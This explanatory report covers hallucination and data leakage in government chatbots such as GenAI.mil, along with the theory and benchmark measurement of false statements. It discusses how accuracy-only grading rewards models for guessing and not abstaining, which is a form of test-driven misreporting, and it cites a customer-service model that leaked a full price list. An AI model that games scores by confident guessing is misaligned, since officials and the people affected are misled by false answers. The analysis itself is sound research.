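# Hallucination and Data Leakage in Language Models Used for High-Stakes Government Work

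## Chatbots in government and the two failures at issue

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. A chatbot is a service built around such a model. People type questions or give it documents, and it returns answers, summaries and drafts. US government departments began giving chatbots to their staff in large numbers in 2024 and 2025, mostly for paperwork.

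Two failures limit what officials can safely do with these services. A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact (US standards documents call it confabulation). Data leakage is the disclosure of information through an AI system to a person or system not entitled to it. The two have separate causes, and fixing one does not fix the other, so a chatbot on a network that lets no data out can still cite a treaty that does not exist.

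### How a chatbot produces an answer

The model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The service picks one, usually at random, weighted by probability, so it does not always pick the most likely one. It adds that token to the text and runs the model again on the result. A page of prose takes several hundred of these steps or more.

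The probabilities come from the model's parameters, billions of numbers adjusted during training to fit a body of text. The basic loop does not look facts up. *The Price of Intelligence*, by Russinovich, Salem and colleagues, points out that billions of parameters cannot hold trillions of tokens word for word, so the model contains an imperfect aggregate of its training text. The paper also explains that, because of the weighted draw, a model might state a fact correctly 99 per cent of the time and get it badly wrong the other 1 per cent. One correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the next will be correct, even if the question is the same.

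A deployed chatbot has several parts besides the model, and most of the trouble with leaks comes from them. When a user types a question, the service builds a much longer text around it and sends the whole text to the model. This text usually starts with a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions about the chatbot's role and limits and is normally hidden from users. The earlier turns of the conversation come next. The model keeps nothing from one answer to the next, so the service stores the conversation and resends it with each new question. Some services also store notes about a user and add them to later conversations.

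A chatbot may use retrieval, in which software searches a collection for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the model's input before it answers. The chatbot can then answer questions about files that were never in its training data, or about events after that data ends. A government example is GAMECHANGER, a search tool covering more than 50,000 US defence policy documents. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office announced the tool's move to the department's main chatbot platform in *CDAO Transitions GAMECHANGER Policy Search Capabilities to GenAI.mil* (2026).

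The model may also have tools, which it uses by including commands in its output to open a file, browse a website or send a message. The service carries out each command and feeds the result back to the model. A model that acts this way is called an agent. Unless the department owns the computers that run the system, the question, the documents and the answer pass through a hosting company. That company may keep records of them, and its terms determine whether it can train later models on them.

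### Hallucination and data leakage in one exchange

Hallucinations come in two kinds. A factuality error contradicts real-world facts. Russinovich and colleagues give the example of a model recommending insulin for severe hypoglycaemia, or low blood sugar, which insulin would make worse. A faithfulness error contradicts the documents the model was given, or adds something they do not contain. A reviewer needs to know the subject to catch a factuality error, but can catch a faithfulness error by carefully checking the output against the documents.

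A sentence can be faithful to its source without being true, or true without being faithful. A summary that adds a true detail missing from the original is unfaithful, which matters in work where readers assume that every line rests on a reported source. A summary that repeats a mistake in the original is faithful but false. Russinovich and colleagues also count omissions as hallucinations. In their example, a summary of a meningitis treatment keeps the antibiotic but leaves out a second drug that lowers the risk of complications. A doctor who relied on the summary would treat the patient wrongly, even though everything left in it is correct.

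Leaked information can reach insiders as well as outsiders. In *Large Language Models*, DeLaCerda, a US Air Force lawyer, observes that prosecutors and defence counsel for the same case belong to the same military legal corps. If one side's prompts appeared in the answers the other side received, the harm could equal or exceed that of publishing them. Leaks can also happen without an attacker. Russinovich and colleagues describe a customer-service model that has access to an internal price list while drafting a discount offer and includes the whole list in the email.

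Both failures can happen in a single answer. The State Department produced an average of 6,300 diplomatic cables a day in 2023, according to the Technology Modernization Fund's *Increasing diplomacy through generative AI*, so a request to summarise one is routine. Suppose an embassy reports in a cable that the host country's trade minister may resign after a budget vote, and attributes this to "a contact in the ministry". An analyst at headquarters asks the department's chatbot for a two-line summary to send to a colleague at another agency. The chatbot retrieves related files, including a note that names the contact. Only four officers should have access to that note, but one of them saved it in a shared folder. The analyst receives a summary stating that the minister, in office since 2021, will resign in March after the budget vote. The summary attributes this to the contact by name.

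The summary has "will" where the cable has "may", and it adds a month that is not in the cable. Both would be faithfulness errors even if the minister did resign in March. The summary's date for the minister taking office is not in the cable either, and it is also a factuality error because the post changed hands last year, after the model's training data ended.

Unlike the other mistakes, the name is accurate and comes from a document in the model's input, so a reviewer who checked the summary only for truth would let it through. The summary leaks the name first to the analyst and then to the colleague. Correcting the other mistakes would not remove the name, nor would locking the shared folder correct the word "will". If the analyst had pasted the cable into a public chatbot instead, the text would have reached an outside company before the model produced any output.

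### How governments grade information

Governments sort information largely by how much harm its disclosure could do, and they decide which computer systems may handle each level. In the United States, the level above public information is controlled unclassified information (CUI), which officials must protect by law or policy even though it is not secret. DeLaCerda's examples include legal documents, law enforcement reports, and personnel, financial and health records. Defense Department staff may handle CUI only on the department's own systems or those of approved contractors, so they may not enter it into the public version of any chatbot.

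The United States classifies information as confidential, secret or top secret. The German broadcaster DW noted in its coverage of the Pentagon's AI contracts that unauthorised disclosure of secret information could seriously damage national security. The standard for top secret is "exceptionally grave" damage. Secret material travels on a military network called SIPRNet and top-secret material on a separate one called JWICS, and special access programmes restrict some of this material further. Other countries use similar systems; Britain's grades are official, secret and top secret.

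Protecting information requires a system of the right grade, and each person who sees an item must also have a reason to see it, which officials call a need to know. In the invented case, the cable and the note could both be CUI on a system fully approved for CUI, and the leak would still happen. DeLaCerda writes that in real systems, approval for CUI does not by itself stop other members of the department from seeing what a user typed if the system trains on prompts or uses them to answer other people.

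An ordinary office can often repair a chatbot's mistake with a correction and an apology. Mistakes in high-stakes government work are harder to repair, for reasons that differ between hallucination and data leakage. After a leak, nobody can change a source's identity the way a company changes a password, or make a foreign government forget a negotiating position. The person harmed by the disclosure may be a contact in a ministry who never used the chatbot.

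Errors are hard to undo partly because of secrecy. The colleague who receives the summary may not have access to the cable, and so cannot notice that "may" has become "will". If the colleague then quotes the summary in another paper, a later reader can mistake the two documents for independent sources. Russinovich and colleagues describe the same pattern among connected AI agents, where one agent's output becomes the next one's input and the origin of a false statement is hard to trace. Governments also act on what they read, sometimes by detaining people or using force.

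Not much government work is like that, though. A wrong entry in a travel form wastes a few minutes. For *Pentagon gives 3 million workers access to special ChatGPT and Grok versions*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) interviewed a person at OpenAI, ChatGPT's maker, who was familiar with the chatbot's uses. That person said most military work is unclassified, routine and heavy on documents. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that description, but the description fits the uses officials have named so far.

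### The scale of use

The largest deployment in the United States with published figures is GenAI.mil, the Defense Department's chatbot platform. (A 2025 executive order renamed the department the Department of War, although a formal change needs an act of Congress.) The platform opened on 9 December 2025 with one product, a government version of Google's Gemini. The announcement, *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025), claims that retrieval and Google searches "dramatically" reduce the risk of hallucination, but gives no figure to support this.

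Users saw warnings about both failures on the first day. Lopez (2025), in *Hegseth introduces department to new AI tool*, described a green banner listing what staff could and could not share on the site, and a reminder to double-check everything the tool produced. Lopez also quoted the department's secretary, Pete Hegseth, instructing staff that AI "should be in your battle rhythm every single day". An employee who followed both the reminder and Hegseth's instruction would use the chatbot daily and check all of its output, which would take up some of the time the tool is meant to save.

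GenAI.mil passed one million unique users within two months, according to the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership*. Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, reported just under 1.7 million users at the start of July 2026. On 31 August, the Department of War reported more than 1.7 million, out of more than three million personnel.

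These totals count everyone who has ever used the platform, and regular use is harder to determine. In June the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, spoke of one and a half million people "using AI every day" (DefenseScoop, 2026). In September James Mazol, a deputy undersecretary, put the number of near-daily users at about half a million (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’ as Pentagon pushes forward*). Mazol's figure is more believable, because Michael's is close to the number of people who had ever logged in when he spoke.

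Two more user counts are hard to reconcile with other reports. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reports that figure from another senior official in the same week that Mazol gave 1.7 million as the total. Mazol's total may have been out of date, since it matches the one from three weeks earlier. Michael also said that the department had only 80,000 AI users in December 2025, but an earlier Air Force chatbot, NIPRGPT, had drawn about 700,000 people before it closed that month, according to SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier*. Use has grown, but probably less steeply than officials have suggested.

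On 31 August 2026 the department added two more products, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and a government version of Grok from Starshield AI. Anthropic's Claude was also due to join, until a dispute with the Pentagon over the terms of military use. ChatGPT Mil and Grok are both accredited for CUI at Impact Level 5, which *The military’s ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon’s GenAI platform* (Oliverio, 2026) describes as a cloud-security standard. It covers data protection, not the accuracy of answers. Quiroz-Gutierrez reported that ChatGPT Mil keeps data inside its own environment and that OpenAI does not train models on it. *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options* (Lopez) presented the wider choice as a chance to get "a first, second and third opinion". However, three models trained on much the same text may share mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among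 three independent experts.

Officials describe mostly clerical uses. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, mentions travel forms. In Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026), an OpenAI official suggested reconciling supply and maintenance updates and drafting transport requirements. Officials from both OpenAI and the Pentagon said in the same article that they did not want to use the platform's models for combat. Hale (2026), in *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*, covered the use of AI for more consequential paperwork, including documents that legislators rely on to oversee the Pentagon.

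Staff had also deployed hundreds of thousands of agents on the platform by June 2026, according to the Chief Digital and AI Office. None of the department's announcements of the launch, the OpenAI partnership or the August additions includes an error rate.

GenAI.mil runs on the unclassified network. Mazol said in September that the department would also put the most advanced commercial models on the secret and top-secret networks and into special access programmes. Obis (2026) reported in *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* that the department had signed agreements with technology companies for classified networks in May, when the starting date was still unclear. SOAA reported that an older Army chatbot, CamoGPT, can already process secret material on SIPRNet.

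Civilian departments have made the same move on a smaller scale. The State Department introduced a chatbot called StateChat in 2024, and by June 2026 it had more than 62,000 users and was present in 98 per cent of US diplomatic posts, MeriTalk reported. Its approval for sensitive but unclassified data took a year to obtain. The department started with 150 testers, then ran a five-month trial that grew to 8,000 people, according to ExecutiveGov. In a survey in August and September 2025, 90 per cent of regular users reported saving time, with an average saving of 1.6 hours a week for each task. These figures are users' own estimates, from the 2,706 employees whose answers were complete enough to analyse.

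## Why language models state falsehoods

Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, they produce a base model by adjusting its parameters to predict the next token in a huge body of text as well as possible. In post-training, they turn the base model into an assistant, largely by rewarding the kinds of answer they want. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue that pretraining leads to false statements even when the training text contains none, and that post-training fails to remove many of them because the usual tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors worked at OpenAI. The group later published a revised version with new experiments in *Nature*, as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

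### Errors from error-free text

Training text contains many mistakes, and models repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues exclude this cause by assuming that every statement in the training text is valid. It is not obvious that a model trained on such text must still make errors, because a program can avoid them by always outputting "I don't know" or by copying out randomly chosen training documents. But both programs fail at pretraining, which aims to match the probabilities of the whole range of text that the training documents are drawn from.

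The proof compares writing valid statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. Call the set of plausible valid statements V and the set of plausible errors E. Half of the items to sort are valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in the kind of text the model learns from, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. Any language model can do the sorting: look up the probability it gives to each statement, and count the statement as valid if that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors. If err is the share of the model's own output that is false, and err_iiv is the share of items it sorts wrongly ("iiv" stands for "is it valid"), then

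err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

This follows from considering the statements above and below the threshold separately. A false statement above the threshold makes up more than 1/|E| of the model's output but only 1/(2|E|) of the sorting test, so each such sorting mistake counts at least double as an output error. The valid statements that the model wrongly rejects are below the threshold. A calibrated model gives all the statements below the threshold about as much total probability as real text does. But each valid statement there can have a probability of at most 1/|E|, so together they can have at most |V|/|E|, and the rest of the probability below the threshold has to go to errors.

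Suppose, for example, that the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and the base model has learned only what birthdays look like. It gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. There are 364 wrong dates, so the threshold is 1/364, and every date's probability is just below it. The model therefore rejects every date, including the right one, and misclassifies half of the items. The valid responses are the right date and "I don't know", so |V|/|E| is 2/364, and δ is zero. The bound is 99.5 per cent, and the true error rate is 364/365, or 99.7 per cent. The model's probabilities are reasonable, but the falsehood appears when the service draws one date and prints it without indicating that the other 364 were equally likely.

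The term δ measures miscalibration in a weak sense, as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and the total that real text gives them. Pretraining pushes this gap towards zero, since a model that gives these statements too much or too little total probability could improve its predictions just by rescaling. This is consistent with OpenAI's tests of GPT-4, in which the base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was less so. The bound also requires errors to far outnumber valid answers, as they do for dates, names and amounts. It should hold for any method that fits probabilities to text, not just for neural networks or next-token prediction.

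### Facts that appear only once

Base models rarely misspell words, because spelling has patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays follow no such pattern, so knowing a million of them does not help a model predict another. For arbitrary facts such as these, Kalai and colleagues derive an error rate from the training data alone. They use the singleton rate, which is the number of facts that appear exactly once divided by the number of training examples. If the singleton rate for birthdays is 20 per cent, a calibrated base model should err on roughly 20 per cent or more of birthday questions.

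The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing's method for estimating how much a sample has missed. If a fifth of a naturalist's catches belong to species caught only once, then about a fifth of future catches will probably belong to species not yet caught. Similarly, facts that appear only once in the training data help estimate how much is missing from it altogether, and the model has no information about the missing facts.

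In full, the result is that with at least 99 per cent probability

err ≥ sr − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where sr is the singleton rate, N is the number of training examples and |E| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. The term with N in it is large for small collections. At a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, which cuts a singleton rate of 20 per cent to a guaranteed error rate of less than 8 per cent. At a hundred million examples it is about 1.5 points, and the guarantee rises to about 18 per cent. The paper also describes a calibrated method whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate, so nobody could prove a much higher floor than this one.

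*Innovation* (2026) explains that an earlier version of the theorem, by Kalai and Vempala, defined a fact as anything that belongs to the distribution of documents. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that is absent from Wikipedia, even a true one. The newer version lets E be actual falsehoods and allows for questions and abstention.

Observed errors mostly follow the prediction. Models seldom get a national capital wrong, since capitals appear many times in training text. Kalai and colleagues expect more errors on facts from obituaries and town meeting notes, and they cite follow-up experiments that largely confirm the link between errors and the singleton rate. Much of what officials need to know is probably also rare in training text, since someone like the deputy head of a provincial customs office may appear in only one press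 release.

The singleton rate, the share of facts that appear only once in the training data, explains invented references less well. Authors publicise their work, so an article's title tends to appear on several web pages, and the singleton rate for references should be low. Yet models are notorious for making them up. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the model is a poor store for titles, less reliable than a database built from the same text. Their clearest example of a poor model is an old type of program that chose each word from the previous two. Given "She lost it and was completely out of" or the same sentence with "He", the program used only "out of" to choose the next word. It therefore treated both sentences alike and got "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

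### Why post-training does not remove the guesses

Post-training reduces hallucination and corrects many common misconceptions that base models learn. Kalai and colleagues think hallucination persists because of how developers grade their models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and zero for anything else, including "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning the point and an abstention has none, so guessing always has the higher expected score. The group reviewed ten widely used tests and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses another model to score replies out of ten. Its grading instructions give an unhelpful reply 3 or 4, but a fair reply containing hallucinations 5 or 6.

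Grading by accuracy alone can hide how often a model states falsehoods. Kalai and colleagues compared two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered 20.6 per cent correctly and 76.8 per cent wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0 per cent correctly and 20.8 per cent wrongly, and declined the rest. On accuracy, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. Its lead came from guessing more often. When the researchers told both models to make their best guess every time, GPT-5-mini answered 21.8 per cent correctly and o4-mini 20.2 per cent.

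The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and that a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero and a wrong answer loses t/(1−t) points. A guess with probability p of being right then has an expected score of p − (1−p) × t/(1−t), which is positive exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75 the penalty is 3 (the 2025 version misprints it as 2), so a guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.6.

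| Threshold t | Penalty for an error | Expected score at 10% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary accuracy) | 0 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −8.0 | −1.0 |

Some tests already penalise errors, but usually without telling the model. In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues tried stating the penalty to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tested a simple safeguard, in which the model generates two answers, compares them, and abstains if they disagree. Under ordinary grading the safeguard looked harmful, because it cut errors but also cut Gemini's accuracy from 71 to 61 per cent. With the scoring rule stated in the question, the safeguard raised the scores of all four models at every penalty, including zero. Without the safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and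 9, so they would have done better by never answering. Stating a penalty is therefore not enough to make a model abstain as often as it should. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), who used an equivalent rule in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, add that such an incentive does not ensure that a model's confidence matches its real chance of being right.

The evidence for this half of the argument is weaker than the mathematics of pretraining. The experiments show that common scores penalise a useful safeguard, but not that developers have rejected safeguards for that reason, and OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than an older model. The scores do create an incentive, but nobody has measured how much hallucination it causes.

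### Whether hallucination is inevitable

The error bound covers base models, but the chatbots that departments give their staff have all been through post-training. A post-trained chatbot can avoid the bound if it is no longer calibrated. For example, it can put nearly all its probability on "I don't know" when it cannot answer a question, even though those words seldom appear there in real text. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme case of a program that never hallucinates because it uses a calculator and a fixed table of questions and answers, and outputs "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, concludes that hallucinations are not inevitable, because models can abstain. That is correct, but the program with the table is useless for most purposes, and the theory does not establish how much less useful a chatbot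 must become to avoid hallucinating.

Adding more "I don't know" to the training text would not be enough, since the theorem holds even for text full of abstentions. This is probably because people write "I don't know" about gaps in their own knowledge, so a model that reproduces the phrase as often as they do will use it on the wrong questions.

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, use a different argument to reach the opposite conclusion. They define a "ground truth" as any computable function that assigns one correct output to every possible input, and they count a model as hallucinating if it ever departs from that function. Their proof uses diagonalisation. They list all the models and all possible inputs, then construct a ground truth whose answer to the first input differs from the first model's answer, whose answer to the second input differs from the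 second model's, and so on, so that every model is wrong on at least one input. If the answer to each input instead differs from those of all the models up to that point in the list, every model is wrong on infinitely many inputs.

The proof is sound, but it has little to do with whether a chatbot will misstate a treaty. Its ground truth is a function constructed so that every model on the list gets something wrong, and nothing suggests that facts about treaties are like that. The proof also counts an abstention as a hallucination unless "I don't know" is the one correct output. The same construction would work against any computer program that returns an output for every input, including the harmless table of questions and answers. The proof does show that no supplier can promise a model that would be right about everything under every possible set of facts.

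Xu's result also leaves the error rate open. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, point out that an infinite set of inputs can have a tiny probability. For example, a model might be wrong about every question longer than a million words, and no user would ever notice. The paper accepts Xu's result, in a slightly stronger form, but also proves that the probability of hallucination can come arbitrarily close to zero with a suitable algorithm and enough good training data. Enough data may not exist for some facts, such as those about the customs official mentioned in a single press release.

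*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) concludes from the impossibility proof that models cannot fully correct themselves, so retrieval and human intervention are indispensable. The advice may be good, but the proof does not support the claim about retrieval. A model combined with a fixed database is still a computer program, so the proof applies to it too. The case for retrieval has to rest on measured error rates.

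### Signals inside the model

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit* that a model's internal state differs depending on whether a question has an answer, which suggests that guessing does not come only from ignorance. They studied ten open models from five families, each with 3 to 14 billion parameters, on three sets of questions. The first set contains questions with no definite answer, the second pairs passages with questions that the passages do not settle, and the third contains questions that require several documents, one of which the testers had removed. Just before the model produced any output, the researchers compared the score of the most likely first token of an answer with that of the most likely first token of an abstention. The higher-scoring option matched what the model went on to do in 97.6 per cent of cases.

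The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions fairly well. Given one of each, it ranked them correctly 81 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But the margin still favoured answering on 27 per cent of unanswerable questions, ranging from 11 per cent for the best model to 41 per cent for the worst. These models contained information that the answer was missing, but it often failed to change their output.

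To find the parts responsible, Nguyen and colleagues attached an adjustable dial to each component of the network. They tuned the dials to separate the two kinds of question, with pressure to turn every component on in one run and off in another. The components that resisted this pressure made up a median of 5.2 per cent of the total. Those that push the model towards answering tend to sit in earlier layers. Those that push it towards abstaining come later, after the push towards an answer has built up, and are often too weak to reverse it. Amplifying the late components up to threefold cut wrongful answers by about a third, but raised needless abstentions from 32 to 41.5 per cent. Even thousandfold amplification did not eliminate wrongful answers.

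A small classifier that read only this group of components chose correctly between answering and abstaining 81 per cent of the time, 12 points better than the models' own margin. It also reduced needless abstentions from 32 to 13 per cent. An equally large set of other components gave almost no improvement on average, which is good evidence that the improvement depends on this particular group. The classifier also helped on two larger models, with 27 and 35 billion parameters, and on question sets that were not used to train it.

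These results fit the idea that training rewards guessing, but they do not test what causes the early tendency to guess. The study also covers only questions that have no answer, so it excludes errors such as giving the wrong year for a real treaty.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the internal steps of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model appears to decline questions about people by default, but internal features that respond to familiar names suppress that default. It therefore answered a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan and declined one about an invented person, Michael Batkin. When the researchers switched on the familiarity features, the model answered that Batkin played chess. It can also give false answers without such intervention when a name is familiar but the model lacks the requested detail. Asking about a prominent minister's minor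 appointments might therefore be riskier than asking about an unknown person.

The two studies describe somewhat different mechanisms. In Claude, abstention comes first and recognition removes it, while in the open models the tendency to answer comes first and abstention appears late. The difference may come from the models or from the kinds of question, and no one has yet run both analyses on the same system.

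### Errors about documents in the input

Missing knowledge cannot explain why a model misreports a document it has just received, and the singleton rate is irrelevant because the fact is in the input. The document only changes the probabilities of the next token, which also depend on what the model learned in training. No step in the basic loop copies a passage from the document or checks the output against it. Nguyen and colleagues cite research that found that separate components handle the supplied text and the stored knowledge. In the summary of the invented embassy cable, the year the minister took office came from the model's parameters.

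Small chances of error also add up. Suppose each token of a 300-token summary independently has a 99.9 per cent chance of staying faithful to the document. The whole summary then has only a 74 per cent chance of containing no error. Changing "may" to "will" leaves a sentence fluent and plausible, so the text that follows may not reveal the error.

Sometimes the model's representation of the text hides the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", a question that contains everything needed to answer it. In ten trials the model returned 2 or 3, and two other companies' models gave answers as high as 7. The model receives the word as a few tokens, such as "D", "EEP", "SEE" and "K", rather than as eight letters, so it has to have learned which letters each token contains. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out intermediate steps before answering, spelled out the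 word and counted correctly. It is less clear what the equivalent of spelling out would be for a hedge in a diplomatic cable.

Grading gives developers little reason to fix any of this. IFEval, one of the ten tests in the review, includes a request for a summary of a Wikipedia page in at least 300 words without commas. The marks depend on whether the reply follows such instructions, so a summary could misreport the page and still pass. Retrieval does not change the incentive. Kalai and colleagues note that when a search does not find a confident answer, a guess still has a better expected score than "I don't know".

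## How hallucination is measured, and current results

Testers use different denominators to calculate hallucination rates. Some count wrong answers as a share of all questions. Others count them as a share of the questions the model did not get right, which gives a higher figure for the same replies. Tests of summaries often count each summary once, however many mistakes it contains. Published rates for leading models in late 2026 range from about 4 per cent to more than 50 per cent, and they are hard to interpret without knowing the denominator used.

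### Questions without documents

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, runs a closed-book test of factuality errors called AA-Omniscience. The model must answer from what it learned in training, without documents or a search tool. The original 6,000 questions, described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), cover 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. An automated agent wrote them from official documentation and other published sources, then reworded or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question about a Privy Council case from 2020.

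The company tested the questions on models from many developers to make sure they were hard enough, so models would probably score much better on everyday questions. The model is told to answer only if it is confident, because giving no answer is better than giving a wrong one. A second model grades each reply. For a question about the heating value of coal coke, where the right figure is 24.8, a reply of "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If the model replies that it is not certain of the value, the question counts as not attempted.

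If c replies are correct, p are partly correct, i are incorrect and a are abstentions, then

accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a)

Accuracy and the net score are calculated over all the questions. The hallucination rate leaves out the questions the model answered correctly and measures the share of the rest that it answered wrongly. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model that is wrong as often as it is right scores 0.

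Two hypothetical models show how far these measures can diverge. Model A answers 80 per cent of the questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 70 per cent of the rest. Model B answers 50 per cent correctly and guesses wrongly on 5 per cent of the rest. Neither gives any partly correct answers.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 80% | 50% |
| Hallucination rate | 70% | 5% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 14% | 2.5% |
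| Wrong answers, as a share of answers given | 14.9% | 4.8% |
| Net score | 66 | 47.5 |

A has a hallucination rate of 70 per cent, but about one in seven of its answers is wrong, compared with one in 21 for B. However, B leaves nearly half of the questions unanswered, compared with only 6 per cent for A.

Which model is better depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score adds one point for a correct answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer, and A scores higher on it. If a wrong answer loses k points instead, A scores 80 − 14k and B scores 50 − 2.5k, so B scores higher once k exceeds about 2.6. At a penalty of 9, A scores −46 and B scores 27.5. An office that would much rather have a blank than a false statement about a foreign minister should choose B.

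News reports often misstate or omit what a hallucination rate is a percentage of. DeepLearning.AI's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* describes it as a share of all answers, yet gives one model an accuracy of 54 per cent and a hallucination rate of 88 per cent. These cannot be shares of the same total, because they add up to 142 per cent. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, presents the figure in the title as a rate "on factual questions", without saying that the calculation excludes every question the model got right.

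### Current scores

Artificial Analysis launched version 1.1 of the test in October 2026. The company cut the set to 3,000 questions by removing those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published with the first version, which developers could have used in training. It also added new questions and corrected ambiguous or faulty ones. Most models score lower on the new set, and the company warns that scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

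In early December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* for both accuracy, at 79 per cent, and net score, at 67. The gap between those figures means that Fable 5.2, at its highest effort setting, answered about 12 per cent of all the questions wrongly, or roughly 57 per cent of those it did not get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4 per cent. According to Voss, Carbon answers at least 45 per cent of the questions correctly. If so, it answered at most 2.3 per cent of all the questions wrongly.

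OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was not in the top three on any of these measures, so its net score was at most 64, its accuracy at most 77 per cent and its hallucination rate at least 8 per cent. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, led Artificial Analysis's September ranking on the old questions with a net score of 44, one point ahead of Claude Fable 5.1.

The table adds some older models. Its last two columns follow from the published scores and ignore partly correct answers.

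| Model | Test version | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong, of all questions | Wrong, of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 1 | 16% | 26% | 22% | 58% |
| GPT-5 (high effort) | 1 | 39% | 81% | 49% | 56% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1 | 65.4% | 63.6% | 22% | 25% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 24% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 12% | 13% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | at least 45% | 4% | at most 2.3% | at most 5% |

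Fable 5.2 and Carbon resemble the hypothetical models A and B. Fable 5.2 has the better net score, but Carbon would overtake it if the penalty for a wrong answer were more than about three and a half times the credit for a correct one. This holds even if Carbon's accuracy is only 45 per cent, and the threshold would be lower if its accuracy were higher.

A more accurate model can also guess more than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured higher accuracy for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 than for any model it had previously tested. But Fable 5.1 also gave wrong answers to 72.6 per cent of the questions it failed to answer correctly, up from 63.6 per cent for Fable 5. The two changes offset each other, so the net score stayed the same.

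A low hallucination rate does not make a model's answers reliable. When the test launched in November 2025, Claude 4.5 Haiku had one of the lowest rates and GPT-5 had one of the highest, yet more than half of the answers each gave were wrong. Haiku kept its rate low by declining most of the questions, and it answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly. In September 2026, MiniCPM5-1B, a model small enough to run on a phone, had the lowest rate of all, at 1 per cent. Jackson and colleagues concede that a program that answered nothing would have scored 0 and placed fourth among the 36 models they tested. Buyers therefore need to see accuracy and hallucination rate together.

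Models have still improved. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models gave more wrong answers than right ones, and that the best net score was 4.8. A year later, Fable 5.2 scored 67 on a harder set of questions.

Small differences in hallucination rates are less reliable. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Fable 5's rate as 55 per cent in June, nearly nine points below the figure that Artificial Analysis used in September. A grading change in August, which Artificial Analysis (2026) said slightly raised scores across several tests, may partly explain the gap. The model that grades the answers has also changed, from a Google model to an OpenAI one.

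Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its Intelligence Index, the overall ranking that developers often quote. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10 per cent of the index and avoiding hallucination 5 per cent. This improves on tests that give no credit for abstaining, but a developer that wants to climb the ranking still has more to gain from accuracy than from avoiding hallucination.

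### Tests that supply the documents

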